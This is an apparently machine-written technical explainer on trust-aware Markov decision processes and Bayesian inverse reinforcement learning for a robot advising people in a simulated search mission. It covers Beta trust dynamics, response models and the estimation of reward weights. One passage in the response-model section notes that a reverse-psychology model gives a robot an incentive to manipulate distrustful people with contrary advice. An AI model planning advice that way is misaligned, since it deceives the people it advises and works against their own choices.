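# Trust-aware Markov decision processes in human-robot interaction, and the estimation of human reward weights by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

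## The task, and the ideas the models are built from

A trust-aware Markov decision process (trust-aware MDP) is a mathematical model that a robot uses to plan the advice it gives a person. The model represents the person's trust in the robot as a quantity that rises and falls with experience, and the robot takes this trust into account when choosing its advice. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) is a statistical method for estimating a person's preferences from their choices. Researchers in human-robot interaction combine the two so that a robot can plan its advice while learning how the person weighs competing goals, such as safety and speed. X. Jessie Yang's group at the University of Michigan developed most of the framework between 2020 and 2024, with Cong Shi, Yaohui Guo, Shreyas Bhat and Joseph Lyons.

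### The search mission

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes the search mission on which the group tests its models. A person and a robot search the sites of a town one after another, and any site may hold a threat. A drone first scans the site and reports the probability of a threat. The robot then recommends either using an armoured robot for protection or entering without it, and the person is free to do either. After searching the site, the team knows whether it held a threat and moves on to the next. "The robot" here always means the agent that gives the advice; the armoured robot is a piece of equipment.

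The robot's advice can be more useful than the drone's reading alone. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) gave human players a version in which the robot has prior information, hidden from the player, about the threat at every site. For simulated missions, Bhat and colleagues set one threat probability for the whole town, such as 0.3 for a fairly quiet town or 0.7 for a dangerous one, and draw the presence of a threat at each site independently. The drone's reading is a random number that tends to fall near 0.9 when a threat is present and near 0.1 when there is none.

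The simulation has only two penalties. Meeting a threat without protection carries a health penalty of 10, and deploying the armoured robot carries a time penalty of 10, whether or not it was needed.

| Person's choice | Threat inside? | Health cost | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter directly | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Enter directly | No | 0 | 0 |
| Use the armoured robot | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Use the armoured robot | No | 0 | 10 |

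The stakes for players in the user studies were different, at 5 points of health and about 15 seconds. The scenario is inspired by programmes such as SQUAD-X, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which people receive recommendations from air and ground robots. Bhat and colleagues call it a simplified representation of such decisions, and the simplification is drastic, with only two actions and two goals.

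### Two goals in one reward

Injury and delay come in different units, so the models need an exchange rate between them. They get one from a weighted sum:

reward = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost)

The health weight w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a person cares about avoiding injury. The weight on saving time is 1 − w. The minus signs make losses count as negative rewards, so the best available reward is the least negative one.

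Suppose the probability of a threat at some site is 0.5. A person with a health weight of 0.8 can expect to lose 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 by entering directly and 0.2 × 10 = 2 by using the armoured robot, so using the robot is better for this person. For a person with a health weight of 0.6, the losses are 3 and 4, so entering directly is better. With these losses, the armoured robot is the better choice whenever the probability of a threat exceeds (1 − w)/w, where w is the health weight. This threshold is 0.67 for a health weight of 0.6, 0.25 for 0.8 and 0.11 for 0.9. At a health weight of 0.5 the threshold is 1, so someone who cares equally about both goals never gains by deploying the armoured robot. For this person, a certain loss of 10 in time is at least as bad as a possible loss of 10 in health.

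A health weight can be interpreted only alongside the health and time costs used with it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) point out in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* that changing the units of a cost has the same effect as changing its weight. They used an earlier form of the mission in which the person decides whether to put on heavy protective gear. They set the time cost of wearing the gear at an empty site to 250 and the health cost of meeting a threat without it to 100, and gave time one-fifth the weight of health.

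### Why a planner would track trust

The robot can work out the better action from the threat probability and the weights, but good advice achieves nothing if the person ignores it. Suppose the probability of a threat at a site is 0.9 and the health weight is 0.8. Using the armoured robot gives a loss of 2, and entering directly gives an average loss of 7.2. If the person follows the recommendation to use the armoured robot nine times in ten and otherwise enters directly, the average loss is about 2.5. If the person follows the same advice only three times in ten, the average loss is about 5.6.

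In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) observed this with a robot arm that cleared a table while a person watched and could intervene. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the wine glass because they feared the glass would fall and break. The robot earned 3 points for successfully moving the glass, 1 for a bottle, and none for an object the person took over. A robot that started with the highest-scoring object reached for the glass, and the person intervened. Chen and colleagues' planner moved three plastic bottles first, when little was at stake, and left the glass until its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. Participants intervened significantly less often with this planner.

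The Michigan papers take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The search mission meets both conditions because the person does not know what is inside the site and could lose health or time.

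Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They borrow a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. In the search mission, a person who generally trusts the robot may overrule it at one site because time is short. Someone with no trust in it may still send in the armoured robot, as recommended, because the drone reports a threat probability of 0.95 and the choice was obvious anyway. How often someone agrees with the robot is therefore a poor measure of trust, and any model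 that infers one from the other needs an explicit assumption about how they are linked.

More trust is not always better. Lee and See use "disuse" for rejecting a capable machine, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers, and "misuse" for relying on a machine inappropriately. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. A planner therefore needs to know how much a person trusts the robot, rather than try to maximize that trust.

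### Markov decision processes

Advice that turns out badly at one site lowers the person's trust, making them less likely to listen at later sites. The standard model for choices with such later effects is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action affects both its immediate reward and the situation it faces next.

The *state* is whatever the agent needs to know about the present to predict what comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once the state is known, the earlier past adds nothing to that prediction. In the search mission, the state is the person's trust in the robot, and the number of the current site shows how much of the mission is left. The *actions* are the robot's two recommendations. The robot treats the person's decision as part of how the world responds to a recommendation, and needs a model of it.

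The *transition* function gives the probability of each possible next state. Roughly, trust rises when the recommended action turns out to have served the person at least as well as the alternative would have, and falls otherwise. Suppose the robot recommends using the armoured robot to a person with a health weight of 0.8, at a site where the probability of a threat is 0.9. If there is a threat, the recommended action carries a penalty of 2, compared with 8 for entering directly, and trust rises. If there is no threat, the penalties are 2 and 0, and trust falls. When the robot gives the advice, trust therefore has a 0.9 probability of rising and a 0.1 probability of falling, so even sound advice will sometimes reduce trust.

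The *reward* is the weighted sum of health and time costs. It depends on what the person does, so a recommendation changes the reward at the current site only by changing the person's choice. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible state. "Recommend the armoured robot whenever the threat probability exceeds 0.25" is a policy that does not depend on trust; a trust-aware policy might use a different threshold when trust is low. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward over the whole mission. Planners usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value in the simulations of Guo and colleagues, a loss of 10 at the next site counts as 9 now, and a loss of 10 at the site after that counts as 8.1.

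### Hidden trust, beliefs and the Beta distribution

An ordinary MDP requires the agent to know the state, but a robot cannot directly observe a person's trust. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent instead receives *observations* that carry some information about the hidden state. It keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after every observation. Its policy assigns an action to each belief. Chen and colleagues measured trust on a scale from 1 to 7, so their robot's belief can be pictured as seven probabilities that change when the person lets the robot arm work or intervenes.

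Chen and colleagues also make planning feasible by treating trust as a compact stand-in for the history of the interaction. In principle, a person's next choice could depend on everything that has happened so far. Each site in the search mission has two possible recommendations, two possible choices and two possible outcomes, which makes eight combinations, so after ten sites there are more than a billion possible histories. In the model, two people with the same trust, facing the same situation and the same robot action, behave alike even if their histories differ.

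The Michigan group describes trust with a Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. It has two positive parameters, alpha and beta, and the probability density at a trust level t is proportional to t^(alpha − 1) × (1 − t)^(beta − 1). If both parameters equal 1, every level of trust is equally likely. Raising alpha shifts probability towards 1, and raising beta shifts it towards 0. The mean is alpha/(alpha + beta), and for a given mean, the distribution is narrower when the sum of the parameters is larger. With alpha = 2 and beta = 1, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.24. With alpha = 100 and beta = 50, the mean is still 0.67, but the standard deviation is 0.04.

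Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, chose the beta distribution partly because people report trust on a bounded scale, whereas a normal distribution would give some probability to impossible values below 0 or above 1. In their model, alpha accumulates good experience with the robot and beta accumulates bad experience. These two numbers are all the model uses from the past to predict future trust. Guo and colleagues could therefore use the pair as the robot's belief in a POMDP, and Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, made it the state of an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve.

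### From choices back to rewards

The person's health weight is also hidden, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to recover it. IRL involves working out which reward function would make someone's observed behaviour sensible. This is the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward function and works out what to do.

In the search mission, this reasoning can be done by hand. The armoured robot is worth its time cost when the health weight exceeds 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability of a threat. If a person uses it at a site where q is 0.5, a health weight above 0.67 would explain the choice. If the same person then enters directly at a site where q is 0.2, the weight should be below 0.83. These two choices narrow the possible range from a width of 1 to about 0.17. The inference is much easier because the costs are known and the two weights add up to 1, which leaves only one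 number to find.

People choose inconsistently, so one odd decision should not permanently rule out a weight. Bayesian IRL therefore keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. After each choice, the weights under which that choice was likely gain probability and the others lose some. Advice complicates the inference, because a person may have used the armoured robot out of concern for their health, or because they trusted the robot and followed its advice. In the second case, the choice reveals little about their weights, so the estimate of the weights depends on the estimate of trust.

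### How the strands came together

Most early studies of trust in automation measured it once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which Guo and Yang call a "snapshot" view. Xu and Dudek (2015), in *OPTIMo*, instead inferred each person's trust continuously, as a hidden variable, from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour. Chen and colleagues connected a trust model of this kind to a planner in 2018. Guo and Yang introduced the Beta model in 2020, and Guo, Shi and Yang used it in a planner for the mission with protective gear in 2021. Bhat and colleagues introduced the armoured vehicle in their 2022 experiment and ended by proposing IRL as a way to learn a teammate's preferences. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, then modelled the interaction as a two-player game in which each player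 has its own reward function. Reward learning had developed separately. Its best-known formulation in this setting, the cooperative IRL of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), treats aligning a robot's goals with a person's as a learning problem that the two solve together. According to Bhat and Shi, most of the reward-learning literature had a person supervising or teaching a robot worker and didn't model trust, while most trust-aware planners assumed one reward function that the whole team knew. Their own work and the 2024 study by Bhat and colleagues combined reward learning with trust-aware planning and gave the person and the robot separate reward weights, with neither set treated as the true one.

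## How the human and the robot are represented

### A game in which one player's strategy is fixed

A search mission has two decision-makers, so its most general description is a Markov game, which extends the MDP to several agents who act on one shared state and receive separate rewards. Guo and colleagues defined the two-player version in 2023 as (S, A_h, A_r, T, R_h, R_r). S is the set of states, and A_h and A_r are the actions available to the human and the robot. T, the transition kernel, gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. R_h and R_r are their reward functions, which may depend on the current state, both actions and the next state.

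The game runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the robot moves first, observing the state s and choosing an action a_r. The human sees both the state and the robot's action, then chooses an action a_h according to a policy f. In the search mission, the robot's action is its recommendation, and the human responds by using the armoured robot or entering directly. Simultaneous moves are a special case in which f does not depend on a_r. If the human's response depends on earlier events, such as the last two recommendations, the modeller can add that history to the state to make the game Markov again.

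Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. Guo and colleagues do not compute one. They assume that the human's policy is stationary, meaning that f is the same function in every round. The human then becomes part of the environment from the robot's point of view, and two averages over the human's possible replies turn the game into an MDP:

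P(s′ | s, a_r) = sum over a_h of f(a_h | s, a_r) × T(s′ | s, a_h, a_r)

R(s, a_r) = sum over a_h of f(a_h | s, a_r) × R_r(s, a_h, a_r)

The robot's action is the only choice left in the new problem. The first line gives the problem's transition probabilities and the second gives its rewards, where R_r now stands for the robot's expected reward over the possible next states.

Suppose the probability of a threat at a site is 0.4, the robot's health weight is 0.8, and the health and time costs are both 10. The expected reward is −2 if the person uses the armoured robot and −3.2 if they enter directly. If f gives a 60% chance that the person will follow a recommendation to use the armoured robot, the expected reward of that recommendation at this site is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−3.2) = −2.48. If f gives a 70% chance that they will follow a recommendation to enter directly, the expected reward of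 that recommendation is −2.84. The robot can compare the two recommendations by expected reward, as it would any two actions.

Under a stationary policy f, a person's behaviour can still change because trust is part of the state. The person can accept advice when trust is high and reject it when trust is low. However, a stationary policy cannot describe someone who works out the robot's strategy and therefore starts to interpret its advice differently. Game-theoretic models in which the human reasons about the robot can describe this, but they are harder to solve.

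The human's reward R_h appears in neither formula, so it can matter only by affecting the human's replies or how trust changes. It affected neither in Guo and colleagues' 2023 simulation. The human and the robot had the same reward function, and the human's replies depended only on the advice and on trust.

### The five parts of a trust-aware MDP

Bhat and Shi start from the single-agent problem and define a trust-aware MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, H). The first four elements are the same as in an ordinary MDP, and H is a model of the human.

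| Part | Meaning | In the search mission |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | The person's trust, between 0 and 1, described by alpha and beta |
| A | Actions | Recommend using the armoured robot (1) or not using it (0) |
| T | Transition function | How trust moves after the team has searched a site |
| R | Reward function | The robot's weighted sum of health and time costs |
| H | Response model | The probability of each human choice, given the advice, the trust level and the human's rewards |

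The robot needs the threat probability to choose an action, but the state does not include it. In the 2021 simulations by Guo and colleagues, the robot solved its planning problem again at each site, taking the threat probability from its own scan for the current site and from pre-mission intelligence for the remaining sites.

A textbook MDP would have no H, because the averaging step absorbs the human's policy into T and R. Keeping H separate lets a researcher change the model of human behaviour without changing the other components. Similarly, Chen and colleagues and *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) both build their planners from a trust dynamics model and a human decision model, which correspond to T and H.

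In the search mission, H affects the robot's rewards but has no direct effect on trust. The team learns whether there was a threat whichever action the person takes, so the person can judge the advice even after rejecting it. Someone who rejects advice to use the armoured robot and then walks into a threat still counts the advice as good. In the table-clearing task of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, a person who stops the robot arm never finds out whether it would have succeeded, and in their data trust stayed level or fell slightly after an intervention. In such a task, the robot has to account for the effect of rejection on trust as well as on its rewards, because a rejected action cannot earn it any trust.

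### Separate rewards

Bhat and Shi give the human and the robot reward functions of the same form but with different weights. The planner maximises the robot's reward, R. The human's reward affects H, because it guides the choices people make for themselves, and T, because people judge the robot's advice by their own weights.

At the site with a threat probability of 0.4, a person with a health weight of 0.8 expects to lose 2 by using the armoured robot and 3.2 by entering. A robot with a health weight of 0.6 calculates these losses as 4 and 2.4, so it favours entering. If it recommends entering and there is a threat inside, the person compares the loss of 8 from entering with the loss of 2 from using the armoured robot, and counts the advice as a failure. The person and the robot agree on the facts and differ only in how many minutes they would accept losing to avoid a given injury.

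Bhat and colleagues call the human's reward function "personal" and the robot's "designer-set", and say that there is no true reward function, although most earlier work on reward learning had one. Bhat and Shi cite a study by Yuan and colleagues, in which a human supervisor knows the true reward function and a group of worker robots tries to learn it from the human's corrections. In that setting, a robot whose weights differ from the human's has made an error. In the table-clearing task, Chen and colleagues showed participants all the rewards beforehand, including the penalty of 9 for a broken glass. Bhat and Shi told their participants only to limit injury and finish quickly, and let them decide how to weigh one against the other.

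"No true reward function" therefore means that nothing in the mission makes one set of weights, the human's or the robot's, correct and the other incorrect. Bhat and colleagues add that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task. In practice, though, the two main measures of success, trust and team performance, both favour the human's weights. Trust rises or falls according to those weights, and both user studies score team performance with the preference that the participant stated before the mission.

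The human's weights can also change what a robot recommends while the robot's own goals stay the same. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, make this point about two of their robots, which had the same reward function. One assumed that the person shared its weights, while the other learned the person's weights but kept optimising its own. They could recommend different actions because they could predict different reactions to the same advice.

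### Treating hidden trust as a known state

In Guo and colleagues' 2021 POMDP, the pair (alpha, beta) represents the robot's belief about the person's hidden trust. After each site, the robot receives one observation, the performance indicator p. In their mission, p is 1 if the robot advised protective gear at a site with a threat or no gear at a site without one, and 0 otherwise. A success (p = 1) adds a fixed amount to alpha, and a failure (p = 0) adds a fixed amount to beta.

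The robot knows what it recommended and learns whether there was a threat, so it can work out p. It therefore always knows the current pair exactly, even though it never knows the trust level. Taking the pair as the state turns the POMDP into a small MDP. If the starting values and the two increments are known, the pair at each site depends only on how many past recommendations succeeded. There is one possible pair before the first site, two before the second and 40 before the fortieth. In a mission of 40 sites, the length that Bhat and Shi used, the robot has to plan for only 820 combinations of site and pair.

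The drawback of this simplification is that the person's choices no longer count as evidence about trust. If someone rejects five good recommendations in a row, alpha rises five times, and the robot's estimate of that person's trust rises with it. In Chen and colleagues' planner, five interventions would count as a sign of low trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning* also treats trust as unobservable. In its setting, a human supervisor can take over from the robot, and the takeover decision is one of the factors in its trust model.

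In the models of Bhat and colleagues, people judge the advice by their own weights. The robot does not know those weights, so it may not know p. With health and time costs of 10 each, however, it needs to know only whether the person's health weight w is above or below 0.5. At an empty site, entering costs nothing, so advice to enter succeeds and advice to use the armoured robot fails for anyone who puts some value on time. At a site with a threat, entering costs 10w and using the armoured robot costs 10(1 − w), so people with w above 0.5 count advice to use the armoured robot as a success, and people with w below 0.5 count it as a failure. Everyone above 0.5 judges advice exactly as in Guo and colleagues' rule.

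Putting a person on the wrong side of the line can badly distort the robot's estimate of their trust. Suppose a robot has a health weight of 0.4 and assumes the person shares it, but the person's weight is actually 0.8. At 0.4, entering is always better, so the robot recommends it at every site. In a mission with threats at 23 of its 40 sites, as in the 2024 user study, the robot counts 40 successes, while the person counts 17 successes and 23 failures. If alpha and beta both start at 1 and every experience adds 1, the robot estimates mean trust at 0.98 when it should be 0.43. The robot would then expect the person to follow its recommendations at nearly every site, far more often than they actually would.

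A rigorous treatment would again be a POMDP, tracking all the pairs that might be correct together with a belief about the person's weight. Bhat and colleagues instead treat the average of the robot's current belief about the weight as the true value. Their participants also reported their trust after every site, which lets an experimenter notice a gap of this size, but robots outside the laboratory will rarely get such ratings.

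### Three models of the human's response

The three response models in the Michigan papers begin with the same assumption, which is that the person accepts the advice outright with a probability equal to their trust, t. Guo and colleagues allow any function that does not fall as mean trust rises, but they use mean trust itself in their simulations. The models differ in what a person does after setting the advice aside, which happens with probability 1 − t. If the robot recommends action a, then

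P(the person does a) = t + (1 − t) × g(a)

where g(a) is the probability that someone who has set the advice aside chooses a anyway.

Under *reverse psychology*, a person who does not accept the advice does the opposite, so g(a) is zero and the probability of doing what the robot recommends is t.

Under *disuse*, the person falls back on their own judgement. Guo and colleagues model this judgement very simply, with the person taking protection with a probability equal to the reported threat probability. At a site with a reported probability of 0.4, 40% of people who set the advice aside would protect themselves, regardless of their health weights.

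The *bounded rationality disuse* model of Bhat and colleagues also lets the person decide, but makes the decision depend on the rewards. Here g(a) is a softmax, written q_a:

q_a = exp(kappa × E[R_h(a)]) / (exp(kappa × E[R_h(a)]) + exp(kappa × E[R_h(a′)]))

E[R_h(a)] is the person's expected reward from action a, and a′ is the other action. With two actions, only the difference between the expected rewards matters, and q_a equals 1/(1 + exp(−kappa × (E[R_h(a)] − E[R_h(a′)]))). If the rationality coefficient kappa is 0, the person chooses at random. As kappa grows, the person becomes nearly certain to choose the better action. Bhat and colleagues set kappa to 1 in their simulations, but the effect of that value depends on the size of the costs. If both costs were 100 instead of 10, a person with a kappa of 1 would choose as consistently as someone with a kappa of 10 does when both costs are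 10.

The site with a threat probability of 0.4 shows how much the models differ. For a person with a health weight of 0.8, using the armoured robot is better by 1.2, so with kappa at 1 the softmax gives a 0.77 probability that they choose it unprompted. The table shows the probability that the person uses the armoured robot.

| Response model | Robot's advice | Trust 0.2 | Trust 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
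| Reverse psychology | Use it | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reverse psychology | Enter directly | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Disuse | Use it | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Disuse | Enter directly | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Bounded rationality disuse | Use it | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Bounded rationality disuse | Enter directly | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The models make nearly the same predictions when trust is high and the robot gives good advice, but when trust is low, the same advice leads to protection 20%, 52% or 81% of the time, depending on the model.

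The influence of the advice is the difference between the two rows for each model. Under both disuse models, this difference equals trust, t, so changing the recommendation shifts the probability of the person's choice by 20 percentage points at a trust of 0.2 and by 80 points at 0.8. Under reverse psychology, the difference is 2t − 1, which is negative when trust is below 0.5. Recommending against the armoured robot then makes a distrustful person more likely to use it, which creates an incentive for manipulation. According to the 2023 paper by Bhat and colleagues, bounded rationality disuse removes this incentive as long as the person and the robot have the same values.

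All three formulas are linear in t, so a robot that has only a Beta distribution over trust can insert the distribution's mean, alpha/(alpha + beta), and get the same result as averaging over the whole distribution. For a given mean, the robot therefore predicts the same response at the next site however uncertain its estimate of trust is.

Linearity also means that a person with a trust of 0.8 accepts the advice outright 80% of the time, whatever is at stake. Suppose the drone reports a threat probability of 0.95 and the robot recommends entering without protection. Even a person with a health weight of 0.8 would then enter unprotected about 80% of the time, although they expect nearly four times as large a loss as with the armoured robot. Real people would probably hesitate after seeing the drone's reading.

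### What supports each model

The team scores lower when the robot assumes the wrong model of the human. In 2021, Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each pairing of the robot's assumed model with the human's actual model, using a robot whose threat estimates were much more accurate than the pre-mission intelligence. When trust started at 0.33 and the humans followed the disuse model, the team's average score was −711 if the robot assumed disuse and −809 if it assumed reverse psychology. With reverse-psychology humans, the scores were −768 for the correct assumption and −878 for the wrong one. When trust started at 0.67, a wrong assumption lowered the average score by no more than 16 points. The choice of model matters most for people who distrust the robot, and trust-aware planning can also help most with these people.

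The reverse psychology model has the weakest support. Guo and colleagues tested it only in simulation and cite one psychology paper for it, *Do people use reverse psychology?* by MacDonald, Nail and Harper (2011). That paper concerns interaction between people, and its title refers to using reverse psychology as a tactic on someone else, not to doing the opposite of what a distrusted adviser recommends.

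In all six conditions of Bhat and Shi's two experiments, participants followed the robot's recommendations more often than reverse psychology predicts, if trust ratings are treated as probabilities of accepting the advice. In one condition, average trust was 0.42 and participants followed the recommendation at 28.2 of 40 sites, against a prediction of about 17. In another, average trust was 0.72 and they followed it at 36 sites, against a prediction of about 29. A trust rating on a slider is not a probability, so the exact gap means little, but distrustful participants clearly did not habitually defy the robot.

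The disuse models fit these numbers better because people often choose the recommended action for their own reasons. To reach 28.2 agreements at a trust of 0.42, participants who set the advice aside would have had to choose the recommended action about 49% of the time. With the robot that learned and adopted their weights, average trust was 0.65 and participants agreed 35.6 times, which implies a rate of 69%. The rate would be expected to rise when the robot's advice is closer to the person's own preferences.

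However, the same data fit an even simpler account in which people ignored the advice and decided for themselves at every site. Bhat and colleagues report that participants' choices were very similar whichever robot they worked with, and suggest that the information on the screen was usually enough for people to make up their own minds. If so, agreement measured only how often the robot recommended what the person was going to do anyway. Under the bounded rationality disuse model, switching the recommendation at a trust of 0.42 should shift choices by 42 percentage points. If people made much the same choices despite receiving different advice, the advice had much less influence than that. Both user studies compare trust and agreement between robots, which doesn't show whether the advice changed people's choices. A direct test would show people the same site with the same drone reading, change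 only the recommendation, and measure how many of them changed their choice.

The softmax half of the model is better supported than the other half, the claim that people accept advice with a probability equal to their trust. Bhat and Shi take the softmax from earlier work on human decision-making and reward learning, where it is a standard way to represent people who usually, but not always, choose the better option.

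### Response models learned from data

Chen and colleagues took a different route and fitted their response model to data from 222 online participants. In their model, trust affects what people believe about the robot, and the belief then affects their choice. A person with trust θ puts the probability that the robot will handle object j successfully at

b = S(γ_j × θ + η_j)

where S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The coefficients γ_j and η_j are estimated separately for each kind of object. The person then lets the robot proceed with probability

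P = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Intervening earns nothing, so the person in effect compares the expected reward of letting the robot proceed with zero.

This structure makes trust matter more when the stakes are higher. A plastic bottle earns 1 point if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. Raising the person's believed chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the probability that they let the robot proceed from 0.62 to 0.71. The wine glass earns 3 points for success and loses 9 for failure, so the same change in belief raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.86. In the later experiments, people did let the robot move bottles even when they trusted it little, and they intervened on the glass unless they trusted it more. The linear models from Michigan cannot reproduce this pattern in the same way, because in them advice has the same influence at every site for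 a given level of trust.

The fit gives only modest support for including trust. Chen and colleagues compared their model with a version in which beliefs about the robot stayed constant. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it, a difference of 3.03. The model with trust has two coefficients per object instead of one, so it has at least three more parameters. By Akaike's criterion, a common rule of thumb, three extra parameters are worth including only if they raise the log-likelihood by at least 3. Chen and colleagues attribute the low log-likelihoods of both models to large differences between users.

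Other groups make fewer assumptions about how trust affects a person's actions. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *When To Seek Help*, fitted an input-output hidden Markov model to the behaviour of people working with a robot. In such a model, the person is always in one of several hidden states, such as low or high trust. Events in the task change the chances of moving between states, and each state has its own probabilities for what the person will do. Researchers estimate both sets of probabilities from behaviour, without choosing a formula that links trust to action. Mangalindan and colleagues then used the fitted model in a POMDP to decide when the robot should ask for help. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) applied the same kind of model to a delivery task and found that people were more likely to let the robot work autonomously when their estimated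 trust was high. The estimates also tracked participants' reported trust, which suggests that the hidden states correspond to something people recognise as trust.

A single model may not suit everyone, even if it fits well on average. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* grouped participants by their trust behavior and found that two models described the sample best, one for "Followers", who are inclined to trust automation, and one for "Preservers", who are not. Each group had its own POMDP and its own best strategy for the machine. In *Bias-aware Human Decision Modeling for Human-Robot Teams*, Challa (2025) used a survey of attitudes to AI to divide people before they had any experience with the robot. She then used mission logs to learn decision trees that predict what happens next from the current task and the person's previous action. For two tasks where prior attitude made a significant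 difference, she built separate human decision models. The Michigan framework uses one formula for everyone and represents differences between people through their starting trust, how strongly they react to success and failure, and their health weight.

The fitted models describe behaviour in the task that produced the data, and a table of probabilities for each trust state cannot predict what people would do if the penalty for injury doubled. Bounded rationality disuse can, because its formula includes the person's rewards, which also makes it possible to learn about those rewards from choices. Under reverse psychology, or under disuse as Guo and colleagues define it, a person with a health weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 0.8 behave identically if their trust is the same, so their choices cannot be used to distinguish them. Under bounded rationality disuse, suppose both have a trust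 of 0.2 and the robot advises them to enter the site with a threat probability of 0.4. The person with a weight of 0.5 would use the armoured robot about 4% of the time, and the person with a weight of 0.8 would use it about 61% of the time.

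## How trust is measured and updated

All three Michigan response models take the person's trust as an input. In the search-mission studies, participants reported it on a slider from 0 to 100, and in the later studies the mission clock stopped while they did so. Without such ratings, a robot has to estimate trust from something it can observe, and Guo and Yang use the robot's record of successes and failures.

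### The Beta model step by step

The model predicts the person's rating after each site as the mean of the Beta distribution, alpha/(alpha + beta). If the advice succeeded (p = 1), alpha rises by v^s, and if it failed (p = 0), beta rises by v^f.

Four numbers therefore describe a person: the starting values of alpha and beta, and the two trust gains. The starting values represent the person's prior experience with automation. Their ratio sets the initial trust, and their sum determines how much evidence is needed to change that trust.

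Guo and Yang wanted the model to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments. Trust at one moment depends strongly on trust just before it (continuity). Failures usually change trust more than successes do (negativity bias). Trust settles as a person keeps working with the same machine (stabilisation). The table follows an invented person who starts with alpha and beta at 10 and has gains of 2 for a success and 5 for a failure.

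| Event | alpha | beta | Mean trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 0.500 | |
| Success | 12 | 10 | 0.545 | +0.045 |
| Success | 14 | 10 | 0.583 | +0.038 |
| Failure | 14 | 15 | 0.483 | −0.101 |
| Success | 16 | 15 | 0.516 | +0.033 |
| Success | 18 | 15 | 0.545 | +0.029 |

Each row builds on the one above, so trust doesn't jump from one end of the scale to the other. The single failure lowers trust by more than the two previous successes had raised it, and it takes four successes to bring this person's trust back above 0.583.

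A negativity bias does not follow automatically. Writing D for alpha + beta, a failure moves trust more than a success would when

alpha/beta > v^s × (D + v^f) / (v^f × (D + v^s))

At the start of the table, the right-hand side is 0.45, which corresponds to a mean trust of 0.31. If this person's trust were lower, a success would change it more than a failure would, because trust would have little further to fall. A person with equal gains reacts more to failures than to successes whenever their trust is above 0.5.

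Stabilisation comes from the growing totals. If the robot succeeds at 80 of the first 100 sites, alpha reaches 170 and beta 110. One more failure then lowers trust by 0.011, about a tenth of what the early failure cost. In the long run, trust approaches

r × v^s / (r × v^s + (1 − r) × v^f)

where r is the robot's reliability, the probability that it succeeds. The starting values have dropped out. For the person in the table and a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, the limit is 0.62. With equal gains it would be 0.80, the same as the reliability. In fact, when both gains are 1, the update is exactly Bayes' rule for estimating an unknown success rate from independent trials. Someone whose failures count for more than their successes ends up with trust below the robot's success rate, however long the two work together.

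The growing totals also make the model slow to react when a robot's performance changes. If the robot broke down after site 100 and failed five times in a row, predicted trust would fall only from 0.61 to 0.56. A real teammate would probably notice much sooner. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes a robot of constant ability.

### Fitting the model to one person

The robot learns the four personal numbers from trust ratings. Any choice of the four, together with the record of p, gives a Beta distribution for each site, and so a probability density for the rating the person gave there. The fit looks for the values that maximise

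sum over rated sites of log Beta(t_i; alpha_i, beta_i) + log P(alpha_0, beta_0, v^s, v^f)

where t_i is the rating after site i. The first term rewards values that make the ratings likely. The second is a prior, which favours values that were common among earlier participants and keeps the estimates sensible while a newcomer has given only a few ratings. Guo and Yang build this prior by fitting each earlier participant with the first term alone.

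Multiplying all four numbers by ten leaves every predicted trust level unchanged, because the factor cancels in alpha/(alpha + beta), but it narrows the distribution around each prediction. The numbers fitted to a person's ratings are therefore larger when those ratings stay closer to the predicted trust levels.

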